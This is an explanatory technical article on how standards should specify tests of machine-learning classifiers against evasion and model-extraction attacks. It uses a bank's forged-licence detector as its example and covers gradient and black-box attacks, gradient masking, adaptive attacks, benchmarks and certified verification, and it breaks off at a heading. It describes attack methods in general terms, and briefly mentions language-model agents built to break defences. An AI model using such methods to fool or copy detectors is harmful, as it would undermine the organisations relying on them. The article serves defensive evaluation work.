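# Standards for testing machine learning models against extraction and evasion attacks

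## The attacks, and what a test standard must specify

A machine learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, using patterns fitted to labelled examples during training. Organisations use classifiers to filter spam, flag malware, verify faces and read medical scans. Outsiders can often send inputs to a deployed classifier and see its outputs, and some have reasons to abuse this access. In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses an input that makes the deployed model give a wrong output. In a model extraction attack, the attacker queries the model and uses the answers to copy its behaviour, its parameters (the numbers set by training) or its architecture (the layout of the computation). Researchers have studied evasion since at least 2004, when they showed that altered messages could get past spam filters. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems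 to be resistant to attack. To check whether a product meets such a requirement, a laboratory needs a written test.

### One detector, two attackers

A bank that opens accounts online might ask applicants to upload a photograph of their driving licence, which a classifier then labels "genuine" or "forged". Some interfaces also return probabilities, such as 0.93 for forged and 0.07 for genuine. These make an attacker's task much easier because, unlike a label alone, they show how close an attempt came to succeeding.

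The evasion attacker has a forged licence and needs the detector to accept it only once to get an account. They make a small change to the picture, resubmit it and look at the probability the detector returns. If the probability of "forged" has dropped from 0.93 to 0.90, they keep the change, and if it has risen, they undo it and try another. Enough of these changes can flip the label. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. An attacker who sees only labels can instead start with a picture that already passes and move it bit by bit towards the forged licence, undoing any change that the detector catches.

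People do attack identity checks, though often with cruder tools. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attacks on ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify people claiming unemployment benefit. In the second half of 2020, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The taxonomy also covers a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical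 optimisation. A test limited to optimised pixel changes would have left out the methods used in these attacks.

The extraction attacker wants a copy of the detector. They upload thousands of licence pictures, record the answer to each, and train their own model on the pairs. The copy might save them the cost of collecting and labelling data, or they might sell it. It can also help with evasion. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who has a model's weights and architecture can mount stronger attacks on it. Even a rough copy helps, because adversarial examples made on one model often work on another. The attacker can try as many alterations as they like on the copy, unobserved, and then submit only the finished picture to the bank.

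Evasion makes the detector give a wrong answer, but during extraction every answer may be correct and every picture may be an ordinary photograph of an ordinary licence. Measuring the detector's accuracy therefore does not show how easily someone could copy it.

Extraction and evasion attacks both take place after deployment. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training, for instance by adding forged licences labelled "genuine" to the bank's training set. Poisoning requires different access and different tests, and is discussed below only where a standard groups it with extraction and evasion.

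### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, like the bank's applicants. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

White-box tests assume that the attacker knows the model, even though the bank does not publish it. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this assumption is very strong, but justify it as a way to measure a system against the worst-case adversary. Testing only from outside is also risky. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), in its summary of earlier work on evaluation, warns that a defence that holds only in the black-box setting may depend on obscurity. Such a defence might, for example, hide the signals that an attacker would follow while leaving the model as easy to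 fool as before. Extraction makes this worse, because a successful copy gives the black-box attacker much of what the white-box attacker had from the start.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as their knowledge of the model. If the bank blurs every upload slightly to remove small alterations, an attacker who knows this can prepare alterations that survive the blurring. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence under test is called an adaptive attack.

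### Accidents and adversaries

Glare, a thumb over the corner or a new phone camera that renders colours differently can spoil a licence photograph by accident. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine and so changes the look of the images its model receives. Machine learning researchers use "non-adversarial robustness" for a model's ability to keep its performance under this sort of noise and change, and "adversarial robustness" for its ability to withstand inputs that someone has altered on purpose. The AI Act covers accidents under "robustness" and attacks under "cybersecurity", so "robustness" can mean different things in the law and in a research paper.

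The two properties also differ mathematically. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label and δ for a change to the picture. A test for accidents estimates a probability: if δ is drawn from the disturbances that usually occur, how often is *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*? A test for attacks asks whether there is *any* δ, of size no greater than some limit ε, for which *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the test allows the attacker. (Some researchers turn the question round and look for the smallest δ that causes an error.)

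A toy detector shows how much the results of random noise and a deliberate attack can differ. Suppose it adds up 10,000 pixel values, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and reports a forgery when the total is above zero. One forged licence scores 1,000, and each pixel may change by at most one unit. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by one unit mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by about √10,000, or 100. The chance that it lowers the score by 1,000 is less than one in a billion trillion, so a laboratory could try a billion noisy copies and expect to see no errors. An attacker who knows the signs can lower plus pixels and raise minus pixels, and changing only 1,000 of them brings the total to zero, so the detector accepts the forgery.

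Real detectors are not simple sums, and the gap will vary from one to the next, but its cause is general. Random disturbances are not chosen to make a model fail, so a model can do very well on average against them and still fail on an input that an attacker could easily find. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, sets the rule that results against random corruption do not count as results against an adaptive adversary. Testing for accidents is still necessary, since most bad photographs are accidents.

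### Requirements, guidance and conformity

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed specifications for a product, process or service. It can define terminology, performance levels and test methods. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many standards jointly, use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. If a standard provides that the supplier *shall* test the detector with an adaptive attack, a supplier who skips the attack does not conform. If the verb is *should*, the supplier can skip the attack and still conform. Much of the best technical writing on these attacks is advice. The NIST taxonomy, for example, recommends evaluation against strong adaptive attacks, but it is voluntary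 throughout.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's shared vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and adds that the outcome can be negative. An assessment is first-party if the supplier carries it out, second-party if a customer does, and third-party if an independent body with no stake in using the product does. An assessment by a consultant whom the supplier hires and controls is still first-party.

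The same vocabulary distinguishes testing from inspection. Testing determines a characteristic of the product *according to a procedure*. Inspection examines the product and judges it against detailed requirements or, where the requirements are general, with professional judgement. "The detector shall be resilient to evasion attacks" is a valid requirement, binding and general. An experienced inspector could form a view on it, but nobody could test it, because it comes with no procedure. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), later guidance for people who draft such documents, treats requirements for the product and methods for checking it as separate types of provision, and lists comparability of results among its five principles. A standard for attack tests needs both types of provision, and it can most easily fail on comparability.

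### The seven elements of a test specification

A test specification must state seven things. The first part, usually called the "threat model", comes from research on attacks and covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The rest comes from conformity assessment. The table shows all seven for the bank's detector, with invented figures.

| Element | Evasion test | Extraction test |
|---|---|---|
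| Target | Release 4.2 of the detector, with its image pre-processing | Release 4.2 behind its web interface, with the usual limits on use |
| Attacker's goal | A forged licence that the detector labels genuine | A model that gives the same labels as the detector |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, including any defence | Black-box, labels only |
| Attacker's budget | ε = 4 brightness levels out of 255 on any pixel | 50,000 queries |
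| Procedure | A named attack with fixed settings and ten restarts, on 1,000 forged licences drawn at random | A named extraction method with fixed settings, using a fixed set of query images |
| Metric | Robust accuracy | Fidelity on 5,000 images that the attacker never submitted |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 90% | At most 80% |

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same output as the original, so a high value is bad for the bank. The query budget is the number of queries the test allows the attacker to make.

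A test standard must specify whether the target is the model alone or the whole system, and which release is tested. Nolte and colleagues observe that the AI Act regulates AI systems, while machine learning research mostly studies models. A laboratory that attacks only the model bypasses the image pre-processing, the rate limits and any human reviewer, so its result may not hold for the deployed product. Updates raise a similar problem, since a result for release 4.2 may not hold for 4.3.

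Evasion attacks can have different goals. An attacker might commit fraud by getting a forged licence accepted, or sabotage a rival by getting their genuine licence rejected, and a detector might resist one attack much better than the other. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, success rates for different objectives measure different risks and are not directly comparable.

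An attacker's strength depends on its knowledge and budget. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that limits on queries, computing power and time directly affect the outcome of robustness evaluations for language models. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A test that stopped at 50 might therefore end before the attack could succeed, and so overstate the detector's robustness.

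The test procedure must specify even settings that look minor, such as limits on time and resources. Some attacks restart several times from different points or search for their own best parameters. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a study of how researchers test robustness, warns that these attacks gain an unfair advantage when a comparison between attacks sets no such limits. In a standard, the limits determine how severe the test is.

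The acceptance criterion is the value or condition that decides whether the system passes. Researchers have less reason to specify it than any other element of a test, because they can compare two defences by seeing which scored higher. Vassilev and colleagues expressly decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because the answer depends so heavily on the application, which is a defensible position for a taxonomy. But without a criterion, a laboratory can report a score and still be unable to determine whether the system passes.

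### How two laboratories can disagree

Suppose a standard specifies every element of the evasion test in the table except the perturbation budget, ε. Instead of setting a value, it allows the attacker to make "changes too small for a person to notice".

One laboratory reads this as 2 brightness levels out of 255. Its attack gets 60 of the 1,000 forged licences past the detector, so robust accuracy is 94% and the detector passes. Another laboratory tests the same detector with the same attack but allows 8 levels. Now 270 forgeries get through, so robust accuracy is 73% and the detector fails. Both laboratories followed the standard and reported their measurements honestly. A supplier free to choose between them will choose the one with the narrower reading.

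The figures in this example are made up, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* does describe the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, as highly sensitive to the choice of ε. One remedy in the literature is to plot robust accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting a single point. With such a curve, the two laboratories would have seen that they had measured the same detector at different budgets. They still could not have decided whether to pass it unless the standard stated which ε counts, because the detector meets the 90% threshold at some budgets and misses it at others.

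Leaving the attack procedure open does the same damage, but less visibly. Both laboratories could agree on 8 levels, and one could still run a weak attack that finds few of the adversarial examples within that limit. Its report would give the right ε and metric, and the detector would pass comfortably. *Evaluating the Evaluators* also describes this outcome, in which an evaluator uses a poor attack to certify a model as robust, but a better attack still fools it easily. The error can only make the detector look more robust than it is, because every adversarial example the laboratory misses counts in the detector's favour.

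## Measuring resistance to evasion by attacking the model

A model's robust accuracy depends on the attack the laboratory runs, and many published claims of robustness failed when someone ran a better one. Researchers responded by agreeing on standard sets of attacks, and later by testing the attacks themselves.

### The attacker's problem

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the bank's detector gives a forged licence a 0.93 probability of being forged, the loss is 0.07. If that probability falls to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.92. An evasion attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise the loss:

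maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *L* is the loss and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which a test can measure in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature (in a picture, one colour value of one pixel), so a limit on it applies equally to each feature. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts the features changed. Papers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight brightness levels.

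For a linear classifier, anyone can solve the problem by hand. Suppose a detector computes the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ from two features and reports a forgery when the score is above zero. A forged licence with features (1, 1.5) scores 0.5, so its margin, the distance between its score and the decision threshold, is 0.5. If each feature may change by at most ε, lowering *x*₁ by ε reduces the score by 2ε, and raising *x*₂ by ε reduces it by another ε. No permitted change lowers the score further, so the decision can flip only once ε exceeds about 0.167. At ε = 0.2, the attacker can submit (0.8, 1.7), which scores −0.1 and passes as genuine. At ε = 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.2, so every attack fails.

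For any linear classifier under an ℓ∞ limit, the largest fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Every feature with a non-zero weight adds to that sum, which is why one-unit changes were enough to defeat the 10,000-pixel detector. Under an ℓ2 limit, the largest fall is ε times the length of the weight vector. Here that length is √5, or about 2.24, and the same licence withstands changes up to about 0.224. A reported ε therefore means little without the norm.

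### Attacks that follow the gradient

A neural network has no such simple formula for the worst change, but an attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once. The attacker runs the model on the original input, computes the loss and its gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

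*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

On the two-feature detector, the loss rises when *x*₁ falls and when *x*₂ rises, so one step reaches the exact worst case. But a network's slopes change as the input moves, so a single long step can miss errors that are closer or in another direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. With ε = 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If a fifth step up takes it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. PGD can start at the original picture or at a random point in the permitted region, and a tester can run it from several starting points, since the results may differ.

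PGD requires the tester to choose the step size, number of steps and loss function. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few steps, so using many steps does not prove that an attack was strong. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

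In a comparison on 43 models, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Mean robust accuracy fell from 54.8%, under the version of ordinary PGD that most often did best, to 54.0%. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with a new one introduced in the same paper lowered the mean to 48.5%. The choice of loss mattered far more than the rule for the step size, but a test report that gives only "PGD, 100 steps" doesn't state which loss was used.

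### Attacks that see only scores or labels

An attacker who receives scores can estimate the gradient by experiment. On the two-feature detector, raising *x*₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so the slope is 2. This takes at least one query per feature. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 features, so each gradient estimate would take more than 3,000 queries.

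Square Attack works by trial and error, without using gradients. It repeatedly changes a randomly placed square patch of the input, within the budget, and keeps only the changes that help the attack. It can therefore succeed on models whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

An attacker who sees only labels can search along the straight line from a picture that already passes to the forged licence. Each query halves the segment that contains the boundary between the two labels, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then searches in other directions for a point on the boundary closer to the forged licence. These attacks most closely match the situation of the bank's applicants, but they can make a model look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust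 models, reports that RayS, then a leading label-only attack, still tended to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the defenders' own evaluations.

Adversarial examples made on one model do not always work on another. Croce and colleagues found that they transferred well between most kinds of model, but poorly from robustly trained models to ordinary ones. A laboratory that tested an ordinary detector with examples made on a robustly trained substitute might therefore find few errors and wrongly conclude that the detector resists evasion.

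### Robust accuracy and why attacks are combined

An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change. A tester who runs several attacks therefore has to combine their results input by input, counting an input as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

For example, a model might classify 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly before any attack. Attack A flips 300 of those 900, for an apparent robust accuracy of 60%, and attack B flips 250, for 65%. Some inputs fall to both attacks, so A and B together flip 380 different inputs, which leaves 520 correct and a robust accuracy of 52%. Reporting only the stronger attack would count 80 inputs as robust even though B flipped them. Averaging the two results would give 62.5%, which overstates the model's accuracy against an attacker who can use both methods.

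Even 52% is only an upper bound, since another attack might flip some of the remaining 520 inputs. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks under the usual norms. No known method therefore solves every case in a practical time as networks grow. Proofs of robustness give a lower bound on the true value.

### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

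A gradient attack fails on a robust model, but it also fails on a weak model whose gradient gives no useful direction, a fault researchers call gradient masking.

Suppose the bank rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying a picture. Rounding removes nearly every tiny change, so the gradient is zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the detector appears immune. But a pixel at 79 rounds to 64 and a pixel at 81 rounds to 96, so a change of two levels can shift the model's input by 32. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, take the step, and then test the altered picture on the system with rounding. Researchers call this method backward pass differentiable approximation.

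Masking can also arise by accident when a model's raw scores are very large. Suppose a model gives two labels raw scores of 2 and 0, which it converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the model's decision, but it makes the losing label's probability so small that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero too. Croce and Hein found this in a published model, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's scores by a constant changed none of its decisions but let PGD find many more errors.

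Their replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the problem. (Logits are the raw scores before conversion to probabilities.) Where the model is still correct, it equals

−(*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃)

with *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ the three highest scores in order. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 500, 300 and 100. The formula needs at least three labels, so a tester could not apply it unchanged to the bank's detector, which has only "genuine" and "forged".

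Other defences add randomness, so the gradient's direction changes on each run. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in tests of nine combinations of randomised model and budget. They reduced accuracy below the claimed robust accuracy in all nine cases, and by more than ten points in seven. In one case, they measured 9.9% against a claimed 47.6%.

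Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the pattern widely known in 2018. They catalogued the ways defences hide gradients and broke seven defences, by the count in Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Their work encouraged defenders to test against adaptive attacks. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues used their own adaptive attacks to break many recent defences whose inventors had tried to test this way.

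In an adaptive attack, the attacker first works out how the defence might stop a standard attack. The attacker then removes that obstacle from the calculation, for example by approximating a rounding step, averaging out noise or choosing another loss, and confirms each success on the unmodified system. The results of 2020 show that saying "we used an adaptive attack" is weak evidence by itself. A reader also needs to know which part of the defence the attack targeted and why the tester expected the attack to work.

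Masking still occurs. Talluri reviews work from 2025 that found it at some settings of TRADES, a widely used robust training method. Other work from that year examined defences that use an image generator to clean each input. The defences' claimed robustness collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients and sampled the randomness correctly.

### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take time and skill. Croce and Hein wanted a procedure that anyone could run without tuning, and built AutoAttack, which applies four attacks with fixed settings:

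- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps;
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the picture towards each of nine wrong labels in turn, for 100 steps each;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, also with nine target labels;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. On 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. The table gives the results for four defences on CIFAR-10, as percentages, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Adversarial training, in the top row, means training a model on adversarial examples.

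| Defence | Accuracy before attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Originally claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 | 60.6 |
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
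| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The model trained with neural level sets has vanishing gradients, and the cross-entropy attack has little effect on it. FAB finds no errors on the k-winners-take-all model, while Square Attack, the weakest of the four attacks against adversarial training, is the most effective against that model. A laboratory that had chosen a single attack in advance could have greatly overestimated the resistance of at least one of these models.

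The combined figure can also be too high. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy for the k-winners-take-all model fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. A black-box attack that outperforms white-box attacks is a sign of masking, since the white-box attacker has more information. Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box result.

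Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings make it repeatable, but they also let a developer tune a defence until its four attacks fail. AutoAttack's use of nine target labels suits research datasets with ten or more classes, so a standard for products with only two labels would have to specify a variant.

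### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks published models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its main lists use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and ImageNet (a large collection of web photographs) with a budget of 4/255. The organisers evaluate submitted models themselves. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, they also show the lower figure.

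RobustBench accepts only models whose gradients are not zero in general, that always give the same output for the same input, and that do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues know of no standard attack that works reliably on models outside these limits. The RobustBench website says adaptive evaluations are very time-consuming and "cannot be standardized". Unlike a research ranking, a regulator cannot exclude such models, because a supplier may well sell a product that rounds its inputs or adds noise.

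*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models across four RobustBench lists. The largest list, for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, held 98 models, none published after 2024. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of pictures correctly before an attack and 75.28% under attack. That is substantially better than the 65.87% reached by the top model in late 2020 and the 44% reached by the 2018 adversarially trained model in the table above, but it still leaves about a quarter of these simple pictures misclassified.

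Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the ranking gives no baseline for judging the loss. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were less accurate on unaltered pictures by an average of 7.6 percentage points on the main CIFAR-10 list and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of all the comparisons used a similar architecture, but including only exact matches barely changes those two averages. If a test sets a minimum for robust accuracy alone, a supplier could pass it with a product that makes many more errors on ordinary inputs.

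Each ranking also reports only one budget. Croce and colleagues caution that a good result does not guarantee safety in deployment, where attackers need not stay within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit.

### AttackBench

A robustness score depends on the attack being implemented correctly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested the attacks rather than the models. It ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks against five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection against four ImageNet models. It limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which produce an output, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. A limit on steps would have been less fair, since some attacks use several passes per step.

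They rate each attack by its optimality. First they plot the model's robust accuracy against ε and measure the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They then construct a best-known curve by taking, for each picture, the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. If *A* is the attack's area, *A*\* the area under the best-known curve and *B* the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded, then

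optimality = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*\*)

For example, suppose a model has 90% accuracy before the attack and the best known curve reaches zero at ε = 10, so that *B* = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If *A*\* is 3 and the attack's area is 4.5, its optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3) = 4.5/6, or 75%. An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%.

Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the two leading versions of Auto-PGD scored about 97.5%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which supports combining attacks.

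The same attack could score very differently in different software libraries. With the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap largely to one default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points and the original from one, so ART's version used up its allowance before it could explore smaller changes. The low score therefore reflects ART's defaults under this limit, and the same code might do much better with other settings. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored 39.1%, against 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The two used different losses by default.

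A standard that requires "Auto-PGD" without naming the implementation, version, loss and restarts would allow differences of this size. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns against using off-the-shelf implementations without validation, especially in regulatory work. A simple check is to remove the limit on ε. An attacker can then turn a picture into a completely different one, so a working attack should succeed on nearly every input. In AttackBench, one library's version of a boundary-following attack succeeded on only 38% of inputs under the ℓ1 norm even with no limit, which suggests a fault in the attack or in how it was used. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors, including crashes, in several libraries.

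Optimality compares an attack only with the best of those tested. The tested attacks may all miss the same errors, and an attack's score can fall when someone adds a better one. AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so its results do not show which label-only attack a laboratory should use on the bank's web interface, or which attack to run on a malware detector.

### Automating the evaluation

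Software can make some of the choices in an evaluation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one that a program assembles from the same components.

Talluri's open-source framework, Auto-ART, automates more of the process. It screens a model for signs of masking, runs attacks under several norms, reports the worst result and links its findings to regulations, including the EU's AI Act. Because a full evaluation can be slow, the screening stage also computes a quick indicator that requires no attack. It compares the distance between classes with the spread within them in the model's internal representations. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the indicator ranked roughly nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack, and was about 30 times faster.

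The evidence for Auto-ART is thin. Talluri, an independent researcher, tested his own tool and tuned the indicator's thresholds on the same ten models. He also reports that the screening detects 92% of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but he chose the threshold to reach that rate. Oddly, Auto-ART's main test for masking flags unusually large gradients, whereas the gradients in Croce and Hein's example had almost vanished. The full screening requires two warnings out of three, so it would catch such a model only if both other signals triggered warnings. An indicator that produces no adversarial examples can help a laboratory decide which models to attack first, but it cannot replace attacking them.

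He also tested the ten models under several norms. They had mostly been trained against ℓ∞ changes, and their robust accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞. The size of that drop depends on the budgets he chose for the other norms, but it shows how much a single-norm test can miss.

Products may also combine several defences, against evasion and other risks, and these can interfere with one another. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that tests such combinations automatically. Sharma and colleagues surveyed 35 defences, got 11 working and examined about 700 combinations. The results depended on the stage at which a developer applies each defence and the order of defences within a stage, so a supplier cannot safely add up scores from separate tests. The framework measures evasion robustness as accuracy on a set of adversarial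 examples. Reusing one set for every combination could make the results too favourable, because examples made for one arrangement of defences may not be the worst for another.

Adaptive attacks are the hardest part of testing to automate because each one requires understanding a particular defence. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues published AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether AI agents built on language models can read a defence's code and break it. According to Talluri's summary, the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real implementations, while a stronger language model scored 54% and 21%. Newer agents may do considerably better. If they become reliable, a laboratory could run adaptive attacks without needing a specialist for every defence. It would have to record the agent's version, instructions and computing budget so that another laboratory could repeat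 the test.

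## Proving or estimating robustness without relying on one attack

When an attack fails to fool the bank's detector, the attack may simply have been too weak. A laboratory can avoid depending on the attack's strength by proving that no attack within the budget can succeed, or by estimating how often random disturbances cause errors. (Parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on neural network robustness, deal with these two approaches.)

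A robustness certificate is a proof that no change of size ε or less, measured in a given norm, alters the model's output for a single input: *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A certified output can still be wrong, so testers measure certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that are both certified and classified correctly.

Proofs set a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attacks set an upper limit. Suppose a laboratory tests a detector on 1,000 forged licences. It proves the detector robust on 640, finds errors on 300, with or without an attack, and cannot settle the other 60. True robust accuracy on this set is then between 64% and 70%, whatever attacks anyone invents later.

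### Interval bounds

The simplest way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation. The tester runs the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network, layer by layer, and checks whether the range of possible scores crosses the decision threshold.

Take a detector with two features and two neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

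*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

score = 0.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

A score above zero means "forged", and a forged licence with features (1, 1) scores 0.5. If each feature may change by up to 0.1, both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ then lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. This is above zero, so the licence has a certificate for ε = 0.1.

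At ε = 0.2, each neuron can reach 0.4 and the lowest score becomes 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the method gives no certificate, even though no attack works. A score of −0.3 would need both neurons to reach 0.4 at once, which would require *x*₁ to be both larger and smaller than *x*₂. Interval bounds can be loose because they treat the neurons as independent, and in a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

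### Branch and bound

A verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) can recover the lost information by splitting the problem into cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *h*₂ is zero, *h*₁ is at most 0.4, and the score is at least 0.1. If *x*₁ is smaller, then *h*₁ is zero, *h*₂ is at most 0.4, and the score is again at least 0.1. The score is above zero in both cases, which proves the licence safe at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.3 the lower limit in each case falls to −0.1, and a real attack reaches it, because the altered features (1.3, 0.7) score exactly −0.1 and pass as genuine.

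In branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds, splits any case that remains undecided, and repeats. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits could produce more than a billion.

Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. The leading programs bound each neuron with straight-line functions of its input instead of fixed numbers. Between −0.4 and 0.4, for example, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds 0.5*z* + 0.2. In the toy detector, the second neuron's input is the negative of the first's, so the *z* terms cancel when the verifier adds the two upper bounds, leaving *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ 0.4. This proves the licence safe at ε = 0.2 without splitting.

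A verification method is sound if it never certifies an input that a permitted change can flip. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either certifies the input or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since they could not decide at ε = 0.2. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks in principle, but a laboratory has to stop it at some point, and the answer for any input still undecided is "unknown".

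Masked gradients defeat some attacks, but they cannot make a sound verifier produce a false proof of robustness, because the verifier accounts for every permitted input instead of following gradients.

### What verifiers can handle

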